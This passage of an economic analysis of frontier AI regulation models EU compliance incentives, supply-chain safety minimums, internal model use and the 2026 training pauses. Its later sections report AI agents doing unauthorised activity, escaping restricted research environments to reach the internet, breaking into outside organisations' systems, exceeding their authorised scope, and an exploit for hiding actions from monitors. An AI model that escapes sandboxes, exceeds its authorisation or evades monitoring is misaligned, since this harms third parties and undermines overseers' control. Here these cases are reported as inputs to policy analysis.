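Meta's revenue is so large that even a modest reduction in a possible fine would be valuable. Its refusal to sign the code suggests that it considered the code unusually burdensome, expected little leniency in return or wanted to put pressure on the Commission. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these motives applied. Meta does sign codes that suit it. Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that in July 2026 Meta joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which fits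 labelling work it had begun in February 2024.

### When it pays to stay in Europe

A developer that leaves the EU can still earn money everywhere else. Write v for its worldwide deployment value, a for the European share of that value, c for the cost of EU compliance and E for the expected penalty. The developer earns v − c − E if it stays and (1 − a)v if it leaves, so it stays when:

av > c + E

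Only costs that the developer would avoid by leaving Europe belong in c. If California requires the same risk assessment, the cost of that assessment doesn't belong in c. A fine for past violations doesn't belong in E either, because leaving doesn't cancel it.

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue has a model worth $3 billion a year, and 15% of that value comes from the EU. Deploying in the EU is then worth $450 million a year. If compliance costs $50 million and the company has a 5% chance of paying the maximum fine of $600 million, its expected penalty is $30 million. Staying is worth $370 million more than leaving. The company would leave only if the EU's share of the model's value fell below about 2.7%.

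The break-even share is this high partly because the Act bases the maximum fine on worldwide turnover. If it used European turnover, the maximum fine would shrink with the European market. The table compares the two rules, assuming that Europe's share of revenue equals its share of deployment value. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| European share | European deployment value | Gain from staying, fine based on worldwide turnover | Gain from staying, fine based on European turnover |
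|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 450 | 370 | 395.5 |
| 5% | 150 | 70 | 98.5 |
| 2% | 60 | −20 | 9.4 |

Whether fines are based on local or worldwide revenue hardly matters when a market provides 15% of a company's revenue, but at 2% it decides whether the company stays. The EU is a large market and can probably base fines on worldwide revenue without driving developers away, but a small country that copied the formula might lose them.

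There is a good reason to base fines on worldwide turnover, which is that a developer that skips safety tests releases its model sooner everywhere and so gains worldwide. In the earlier example, it would take a fine above about $290 million to deter the developer from skipping a week of tests. A fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover would be $600 million, which is enough, whereas 3% of its European turnover, which is 15% of the total, would be only $90 million.

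Unlike with a fine, a developer forced to withdraw a model loses at most its European deployment value, which it would also lose by leaving Europe. The threat of withdrawal therefore affects developers with large European sales most, and it gives those with small sales much less reason to leave than a fine does.

The €15 million alternative affects small companies most, because it exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with less than €500 million in revenue. A start-up with €20 million in revenue, €3 million of it from the EU, could be fined up to five times its European sales. The state laws exempt companies of this size from their main fines. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on such a company, but the start-up's investors may not want to rely on that.

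### Threats, delays and withdrawals

Technology companies have often blamed European regulation for missing products. The best-known cases from 2023 and 2024 involve several different laws:

| Case | Law at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | AI Act, then still a draft | Sam Altman said OpenAI would leave the EU if it couldn't comply. Within days, he said it had no plans to leave. |
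| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy | OpenAI blocked access for about four weeks after an order from the Italian regulator. |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Privacy | Google launched in the EU in July, about two months after its wide international release. |
| Meta's AI assistant, 2024 | Privacy | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025. |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, 2024 | Mainly privacy | Meta withheld them from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. |
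| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Competition | Apple delayed it in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. It reached European iPhones in spring 2025. |

Only the first case concerns the AI Act, and OpenAI didn't carry out the threat. In the others, companies withheld or suspended products because of privacy or competition law. All these cases also began before August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so they are weak evidence about how developers respond to those duties.

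Most of the companies chose a delay over a permanent exit, which fits the condition. With European deployment worth $450 million a year, a two-month delay costs $75 million, while a permanent exit costs $450 million every year. The delay is worthwhile if talking to the regulator first lowers the compliance cost and the expected penalty by more than $75 million in total.

Threats to leave the EU market deserve scepticism, because a company risks little by making them and may persuade legislators to soften a law. Explanations for delayed launches deserve the same scepticism, since a company may blame EU rules when its product isn't ready in 24 languages.

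Google's recent experience is a better guide to how a company with large European sales responds to a fine. In July 2026, the Commission fined it a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Google then changed how it displays search results to stop favouring its own services. Its European business is so valuable that a single fine of this size could hardly make leaving worthwhile.

Regulation has driven some smaller products off the market. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites another working paper, which found that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to exit and reduced consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay, by about a third. Most apps earn very little, so even a small compliance cost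 can exceed their value. A frontier model that earns billions is in a very different position, but the Act also covers small developers, who could face the same problem.

### What compliance might cost

The figures that O'Keefe and Frazier collect come from other industries, which makes them a rough guide to what frontier developers might spend. They also differ enormously:

- The economists Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang estimated that an average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.
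- HSBC estimated that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year on complying with rules against financial crime, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its US business.
- Dawson and Sabharwall put the extra cost of meeting nuclear quality requirements at 23% for concrete and 41% for steel.

A frontier developer with a $2 billion payroll would spend about $27 million a year at the average firm's rate. A nuclear-style premium of 41% on a $1 billion training run would instead cost it $410 million. Adding the $30 million expected penalty brings the total to $440 million, just below the $450 million that Europe is worth in the example. The developer would stay in Europe in either case, but in the second it would gain only $10 million by doing so.

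The AI Act's duties look much closer to the first case. Most involve tests, documents, security and staff, and the major developers already do much of this work. Delay is the largest uncertainty. At $450 million a year, each month that a developer holds a model back from Europe costs $37.5 million, more than the whole $27 million estimate.

The ratio of these costs to training costs depends on the size of the model. O'Keefe and Frazier note that training with 10^26 operations, the American threshold, cost roughly $100 million in 2023. If cost is proportional to computation, a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would have cost about $10 million. A fixed compliance cost of $5 million would be 5% of the training cost at the American threshold but 50% at the European one. Falling computing prices also bring more small developers above a fixed threshold. The proposal for four governing institutions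 discussed earlier describes compliance as a small fraction of development costs, which is more convincing for the largest models than for those just above the EU's threshold.

### If AI does the compliance work

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, but they agree that AI will make some regulation cheaper. AI systems could run safety tests, search another model for weaknesses, monitor for incidents, draft reports and answer regulators' questions. In the example, cutting the compliance cost from $50 million to $5 million would lower the break-even European share from about 2.7% to 1.2%. Automation would help small developers most if they could buy the same tools as large ones.

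*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes writing this into law through "automatability triggers". A legislature would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. The paper's example is a law restricting the export of models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model, though the numbers are placeholders.

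A trigger would limit the cost of compliance for every company, whereas computing thresholds only exempt those probably too small to afford it. The trigger would also give software companies a reason to build compliance tools, because customers would need them as soon as the law took effect.

The proposal has a serious timing problem, which *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* acknowledges. Dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tools that test for them, leaving the public unprotected when the rule is most needed. The risk is greatest for biology, where testing still relies heavily on human experts. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting a date by which the rule must take effect, but companies would then lose the guarantee of low costs.

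A trigger could also discourage frontier developers from building the testing tools. They are among the companies best able to build them, but they would be subject to the rule once the tools existed. If compliance would cost a developer $50 million a year in delays and lost sales, it saves that amount for every year the trigger is not met. Independent suppliers would have an incentive to build the tools, but they might need access to the developers' models to make a good test.

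When tests are cheap, developers can also afford to gamble on passing, as they can with licences. If a pass from the approved tool were conclusive proof of compliance, a developer could submit 100 variants of a dangerous model for $1 million. If the tool wrongly passed 1% of dangerous models and its results were independent, the chance that at least one variant passed would be 63%. The regulator would have to charge more per attempt, limit the number of attempts or keep the developer liable despite a pass. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest letting approved tools create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, and would deny this protection to firms that manipulate the tools.

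Automation cannot reduce some compliance costs much. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre, and a mandatory six-month wait takes six months however good the software is. For a developer with valuable models, delay may be most of the compliance cost, so automation would help mainly by shortening tests. Tests could also become less reliable as they become cheaper. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

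The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models already apply, so a trigger would now mean suspending them. The code of practice is a more practical way to use the savings from cheaper testing. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and could ask for more thorough testing as testing gets cheaper, leaving the total cost to developers unchanged. But signatories have to sign each updated version, and a company can decline if it finds the new terms too demanding.

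## Minimum standards for a model's developer and for firms that build on it

The simple threshold rule treats the developer as the only company that makes a model safe. But many people use frontier models through products that other companies sell. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) gives the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which adapt OpenAI's models with their own legal data and sell the results as legal assistants. The safety of such an assistant depends on the work of both OpenAI and the downstream firm that adapts its model. If a regulator requires more safety work from one of them, the other may do less.

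A model's developer and the downstream firms that build on it are each better placed to handle some of the risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a developer can stop a model from producing prohibited content more reliably than dozens of downstream firms can. But the developer cannot foresee every risk that arises when a downstream firm connects the model to the firm's own tools. The EU's AI Act therefore gives separate duties to companies that provide models, build systems on them and deploy those systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a downstream firm takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system.

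### Two companies that share the revenue

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model the choice as a game with five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's general model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer will receive a share δ.
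3. The developer chooses the performance and safety of the general model and pays for them.
4. The downstream firm can improve both further and pays for the improvement.
5. Customers pay more for a product that performs better or is safer, and the companies split the money.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both get nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance. Write β₀ for the safety of the general model and β₁ for the safety of the finished product. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. The payoffs are:

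- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Downstream firm: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Because of the squares, each improvement costs more than the one before. Without regulation, the developer contributes δr/2c₀ and the downstream firm contributes (1 − δ)r/2c₁. If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

### How a weak minimum lowers safety

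Suppose the regulator now requires the finished product to reach 0.49, which the companies already exceed. The rule can still do harm, because the developer knows that the downstream firm will have to reach 0.49 even if the developer puts no safety work into the general model.

If the developer does nothing, its share of the revenue falls only from 0.25 to 0.245 and it saves its safety cost of 0.0625, so its payoff rises to 0.245. The downstream firm has to do all the safety work, which leaves it with a payoff of only 0.0049, but that is still better than abandoning the product. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

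Without the rule, the developer could not have done this profitably. The downstream firm would have stopped at 0.25, and the developer would have earned only 0.125.

The drop can be much larger than 0.01. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, so one just above 0.375 reduces safety by almost a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so the rule has no effect.

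Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some minimum on the downstream firm alone lowers safety. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer's share is larger. In another of their examples, three downstream firms use the same general model. A minimum of 1.2 on those firms alone makes two of the three products less safe and lowers total safety across all three.

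The companies know about the rule before they agree on a split, but bargaining does not solve the problem. If they choose the split that maximises their combined profit under the 0.49 minimum, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and the downstream firm earns nothing. If they choose a split that gives them equal profits, each earns about 0.125, a third less than without the rule. Final safety is 0.49 in both cases. The developer cannot credibly promise to maintain its effort, because it gains by cutting that effort once the split is settled.

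### Why stronger minimums on both can help

The next table keeps the equal split and compares different rules.

| Minimum for general model | Minimum for finished product | Developer's contribution | Downstream firm's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
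| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Minimums of 0.5 and 1 double the safety of the product and raise both companies' profits by a third. Without regulation, each company does too little safety work because it gets only half of the resulting revenue. Both would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to do so unless the minimums require it.

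A minimum of 1 on the finished product alone achieves the same level of safety, but the developer then does only enough to keep the downstream firm from leaving. A minimum on the general model alone raises safety less and costs the developer a third of its profit.

Minimum standards for both companies can also be too strict. If each has to contribute the same amount, both do better than they would without regulation as long as final safety is below 1.5. Above 2, the revenue no longer covers the cost, so they don't release the product.

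Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that raising both minimums slightly above the voluntary levels benefits both companies, for any split that gives each a share. They suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation, though companies may also want to hamper rivals.

A more serious difficulty is that if a regulator can measure each company's contribution well enough to enforce two minimums, the companies could probably write the same figures into their contract and get the same gain on their own. They can't do this in the game because they can bargain only over revenue. A public rule might still be cheaper than a contract when one audit of a general model can serve hundreds of customers, or when a small firm cannot afford to sue its supplier.

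In the full game, the companies choose performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of it by computer and again found that some minimums were harmful and others mutually beneficial. When only the downstream firm faced a minimum, the developer worked only on performance and left safety to the downstream firm. When both companies faced minimums and work on one quality made the other cheaper to improve, both did more than the rules required.

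All of this assumes that customers pay for safety. If they don't, neither company does any voluntary safety work, so a weak minimum cannot reduce it, but stronger minimums lower profits instead of raising them. The claim that regulation can benefit every company it covers therefore shouldn't be extended to safeguards that protect only outsiders.

### When downstream firms compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that supplies several competing firms, and finds that minimum standards do not backfire. The firms use the general model to cut their production costs, but bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the developer over an access fee, chooses how much safety training to add, and competes with the other firms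 for customers.

In the main version of the economic model, the developer does not pay for accidents. It still has a reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay a higher fee for an AI model that costs them less in accidents or extra training. How much the developer gains depends on its bargaining power.

Suppose ten firms use the same general model. Accidents cost each firm 64 divided by the amount of safety data behind its product, and each unit of data costs 1. Each firm wants 8 units, since a ninth would cost more than the accidents it prevented. The developer's data suits the firms' tasks less well, so n units of it are worth only √n units of a firm's own data, but all ten firms benefit from it.

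If bargaining gives it half of each firm's gain, the developer's best choice is to buy 6.25 units. These are worth 2.5 units to each firm, and each firm adds the remaining 5.5 itself.

The companies could reach the same safety for less money. If the developer bought 25 units, they would be worth 5 to each firm. The developer would spend 18.75 more, while the firms would save 2.5 each, or 25 in total. But the developer would receive only half of that saving, 12.5, so it does not make the investment. The firms would gain by covering the 18.75 together, but no firm would pay it alone to save 2.5, and each negotiates separately, only after the developer has finished its safety work.

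In this example, the developer's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because the firms make up the difference. With 50 such firms, the developer would supply the equivalent of about 9.3 units and the firms would add nothing. Any shortfall in the developer's investment would then reduce the safety of every product.

Competition has two opposing effects on the firms' own investment. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Part of its gain comes at their expense, so firms invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also shrinks each firm's business, so each has less to lose from accidents. If accident costs fall as in the example and products are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that five competing firms each want about 53% more safety data than would be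 best for the industry. Yet each wants about 17% less than it would with only one rival, so more competition doesn't necessarily make products safer.

### Moderate rules, strict rules and subsidies

In the ten-firm example, a minimum of 8 or less on finished products has no effect. A minimum of 10 makes each firm add 7.5 units instead of 5.5. If the general model saves each firm 20 in production costs, this minimum reduces each firm's gain from using the model from 6.5 to 6.1, after accident and data costs but before the fee. A minimum of 16 reduces the gain to 2.5. At about 18, the fees no longer cover the developer's costs, so it withdraws the model and the firms go back to working without it. The participation constraint therefore applies to the developer and the firms together, since a rule that is too strict for one side also deprives the other of its business.

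Tsoy also asks when a minimum raises market welfare, which he defines as company profits plus what consumers gain from the products. With two competing firms, a minimum somewhat above the voluntary level always raises it. With five, it does so if their products are not too similar. In more competitive markets, firms may already provide more safety than is best by this measure. But the measure leaves out direct harm to consumers, so it probably understates the case for regulation. When an appendix adds this harm, the best level of safety usually rises. The exception is harm that companies can do little to prevent, because lower costs then lead to more sales and therefore more accidents.

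The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. If the government paid half the cost of the downstream firms' data, each firm would want about 11.3 units instead of 8. The developer would cut its own contribution from 2.5 to 1.25, because its data would save the firms less. Safety would still rise, but the subsidy would cost the government about 50.

If the government instead paid half of the developer's costs, the developer would buy the 25 units that minimise total spending. The subsidy would cost about 12, less than the companies would gain, so the government could recover the money by taxing them. But final safety would stay at 8 because the firms would cut back. A subsidy to the developer raises safety only when the firms add nothing themselves.

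Governments already subsidise the adaptation of AI models for other reasons. According to Qian and colleagues, Beijing has committed 100 million yuan a year to computing subsidies for companies that offer large-scale AI model services. Their model concerns product quality rather than safety, and in it such subsidies help consumers only when the costs of computing and preparing data are already fairly low.

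### Why the two models disagree

The models differ in what happens when the developer does less.

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| What safety brings | Higher revenue | Fewer costly accidents |
| When the companies agree on payment | Before the developer's safety work | After it |
| How a downstream firm responds if the developer does more | Adds the same amount as before | Cuts its own work by the same amount |
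| Weak minimum on the finished product | Can lower safety | Has no effect |
| Moderate minimum on the general model | Raises safety | Saves money if firms are still adding their own work |

In the game with a fixed revenue split, the developer can leave work to the downstream firm and keep the same share, but in Tsoy's model a developer that does less has to accept a lower fee. Downstream firms also aim for a fixed total, so they reach 8 units in the example even if the developer does almost nothing. A minimum below 8 therefore never makes them do more than they already would.

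Tsoy attributes the backfiring to the simple cost functions Laufer and colleagues use and to the fact that they don't model competition and bargaining directly. The order of events seems just as important. A long-term contract signed before the developer trains its next model resembles the first game, while a fee negotiated for a finished model resembles the second.

The two models also lead to different advice about where to put a minimum. In Tsoy's example, requiring the developer to buy 25 units of safety data would save money but leave final safety at 8. To raise final safety, the regulator would have to require more than 64 units, enough to replace all the firms' own work. Whether downstream firms cut back when the developer does more safety work may therefore matter more to the regulator than whether weak rules backfire.

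*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Shavell's theory of accident law to argue that a party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. But Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from downstream firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees and everyone's safety work stays the same. This result assumes that the developer and the downstream firms bargain over the downstream firms' safety work as well as the fee. Adding new liability increases safety work if accidents are easy to prevent. Otherwise, it may reduce safety work by making the product less profitable.

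Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. But his model suggests one way a minimum standard for downstream firms could help even if accidents cost those firms nothing. The rule would give safety a commercial value, because the firms would have to comply and would therefore pay more for a general model that already did part of the safety work.

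### What the regulator would have to measure

A regulator that sets a minimum only for finished products has to know how safe they would be without the rule, or the rule could make them less safe. Suppose it believes the voluntary safety level in the first example is 0.40 when it is 0.50. It sets the minimum at 0.45, expecting an improvement, and safety falls to 0.45. Testing products before the rule takes effect would help, but the voluntary level will change as models and customers change.

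A regulator that sets minimums for both the developer and the firms also has to know their costs and how they share the gains, and it has to test the general model separately from the finished product. To choose between subsidizing the developer and subsidizing the firms, it needs evidence on how useful the developer's safety work is in each firm's product and how much the firms cut back their own safety work when the developer does more.

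Neither model allows for the downstream firm making the general model less safe, although fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses duties for developers that could address this risk, such as vetting customers, monitoring or restricting modifications, and building in a safety buffer that survives some fine-tuning. A regulator would have to test whether a general model still meets its minimum standard after the changes customers are likely to make.

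Downstream firms may not know how safe the general model is either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody in the chain has complete information about the system. In the ten-firm example, if a firm thought the developer had contributed 5 units when the developer had contributed only 2.5, the firm would add 3 and end up with 5.5 instead of 8. Requiring developers to share their test results with customers might therefore improve safety without any new minimum.

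Qian and colleagues report that developers typically charge one fee for fine-tuning, based on the amount of data, and another for using the finished model. This is closer to the fee per unit of use in one version of Tsoy's model than to the revenue split in the backfiring game. A fee per unit discourages use, so the developer gains less from safety work than it would under a subscription. In the ten-firm example, if products are halfway between unrelated and identical, the fee lowers the developer's contribution by about 19%. Neither model covers small customers that pay a published price and may not bargain.

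Some downstream firms also invest heavily in quality. A team of lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions to fine-tune CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant, according to Qian and colleagues. This example doesn't show whether such firms would invest less if OpenAI invested more.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes what is probably the largest public dataset on these relationships. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues searched for documents about 36 major model providers and used a language model to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents. The dataset can help a regulator see who supplies whom and how concentrated the supply is. It also covers investments, which matter because a developer that owns part of a customer bears some of the costs it passes on to that customer. In the example with a minimum of 0.49, a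 developer that owned about 42% of the downstream firm would no longer gain by cutting back.

But Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals, so the dataset is weakest on bargaining power, fees and safety terms in contracts. A regulator would have to get this information from the companies, which have reason to exaggerate their costs. Even with the contracts, it would not know how each company would respond to a new minimum. It could introduce the minimum in a single industry first and compare products before and after. That test might underestimate the risk of backfiring, though, because a developer that sells the same general model to many industries has little reason to weaken the model for one of them.

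## Internal use and the training pauses of 2026

A developer can profit from a model without releasing it, because its own staff can use the model to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. If a rule covers only release, the developer's outside option is worth whatever this internal use earns. A regulator that refuses approval then takes away only the extra value of release.

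### A model kept in-house

Suppose a model will be useful for a year before its successor replaces it. Internal use is worth $100 million a month to the developer, or $1.2 billion in total. Release would add only $360 million, because most customers already pay for the developer's older model. Meeting the safety standard would cost $400 million. Of this, $250 million would go to protecting the model from theft and monitoring it for escape attempts, and $150 million to safeguards against misuse by customers.

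If the developer complies and releases the model, it gains $1.16 billion. If it instead delays release until the successor is ready, it keeps using the model, avoids the compliance cost and gains $1.2 billion. It therefore keeps the model in-house and never does the $250 million of work on security and monitoring. In millions of dollars, its gains are:

| Developer's choice | Rule covers release only | Rule also covers internal use |
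|---|---|---|
| Meet the full standard and release | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| Keep the model in-house | 1,200 | 950 |

If the rule also covers internal use, the developer has to spend the $250 million either way. Release then costs only $150 million more and brings in $360 million, so the developer releases the model.

Growth in internal value weakens the threat of refusal. In the example, the developer loses 23% of the model's total value if it is refused, but would lose only 13% if internal use were worth twice as much. This growth doesn't by itself make release less attractive, because the developer can use the model internally whether or not it releases it. A shortage of chips can make release less attractive, since chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time.

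Keeping a model in-house may be a good outcome if the only danger is misuse by customers, but the incidents of 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer choosing between $1.16 billion and $1.2 billion has no reason to count such losses unless it has to pay for them.

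### What developers say about internal value

Most evidence that internal use is valuable comes from the developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities.

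None of these figures measures value in money. A model can write most of a company's code without saving most of its engineers' time, because people still have to decide what to build and check the result. Giansiracusa, one of the critics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thought the code figures showed a helpful technology and saw no cause for alarm. Still, both companies describe AI doing research work that they would otherwise pay scarce specialists to do, so the value of internal use is probably large and growing.

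### Regulating the company instead of the model

Existing laws regulate internal use mainly by requiring documentation. The three state laws require summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, but none sets a safety standard that a model must meet before its developer starts using it. The Commission interprets the EU's AI Act as applying during testing only if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

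In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company as a whole, which would cover internal use. The law could apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research or computing power passes a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. The law's duties would concern the company's activities generally, including how it handles secret algorithms and watches for sabotage by insiders.

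Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to regulating individual models is that training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly used less computation than the threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Internal use makes the problem harder, because a developer could use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a more capable successor that falls below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, before a rule that starts at release would apply.

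A test based on research spending would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which the $500 million revenue test in the state laws misses. But a company might escape it by moving spending to a partner or by building a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what the law should require of the companies it covers.

Company-level duties would remove the advantage of withholding a model, as in the right-hand column of the table, but only if the regulator could detect violations. The developer in the example would be $40 million better off secretly using the model without the required security than complying and releasing it. If the regulator had a 10% chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $400 million. For a model with no release value, the developer would save $250 million by violating the rules, so the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion.

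Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would apply directly to internal use. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and regulators could block either activity. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, though they could use it for safety work in the meantime.

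If all the internal value in the example came from building the next model, a 90-day wait would cost the developer about $300 million. The developer would lose this whether or not it released the model, so the wait wouldn't affect its decision to release. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes as giving human researchers time to study the new model. At the same rate, 14 days would cost about $47 million.

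### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

In the second half of 2026, both companies gave up some of this value without a regulator ordering them to:

| Decision | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (August) | The Hugging Face attack and signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities | Two weeks; its largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments (August) | Concerns about alignment and security | Several weeks |
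| OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models (September) | A research model got limited access to the internet | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Open-ended when reported |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model (November) | To improve security and alignment first | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

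In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the August pause covered this kind of training for the latest models intended for release. Smaller experiments continued. OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments and expand its monitoring. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller training runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

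OpenAI said the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It did say that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. If running those models cost $1 billion a year, monitoring would add about $200 million, and that cost continues after the pause ends. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million. That estimate doesn't include the pause.

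Delaying a model worth $3 billion a year costs about $58 million a week, by the earlier estimate. If a pause delayed such a model's release by the same length of time, it would cost roughly $115 million for two weeks, $90 million for 11 days and $350 million for six weeks. The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 would depend on how long OpenAI held it back. Actual costs could be lower, because staff can do other useful work during a pause, or higher if a rival takes the lead.

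The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training. Separately, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research reported an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

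In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days after the article appeared, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests earlier in the year.

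Anthropic's November delay is longer but also partial. It applies to pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

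Anthropic paused in August and November even though, in February 2026, it had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer rely on it to do so.

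### When a pause pays only if the rival pauses too

Suppose two developers would each earn $500 million over the next few months if neither paused and no accident happened. A pause costs a developer $50 million in delayed sales. A developer that doesn't pause can expect to lose $150 million from accidents with its own models, and those accidents also cost its rival $50 million because the public loses trust in the whole industry. If only one developer pauses, it loses $200 million of business. The other gains just $50 million of this, because most of the customers go to other companies or put off buying.

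The table gives developer A's payoff first and developer B's second, in millions of dollars:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 450, 450 | 200, 400 |
| A continues | 400, 200 | 300, 300 |

If B pauses, A gets 450 by pausing and 400 by continuing, so it does better to pause. If B continues, A gets 300 by continuing and 200 by pausing, so it does better to continue. Both developers prefer a joint pause to a race, but each will pause only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

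Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does. The earlier example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a developer that continues alone gains $150 million of its rival's business instead of $50 million. It then earns $500 million, compared with $450 million in a joint pause. Trust alone is no longer enough, because even a developer certain that its rival will pause prefers to continue. A joint pause would hold only with a penalty of more than $50 million for breaking it.

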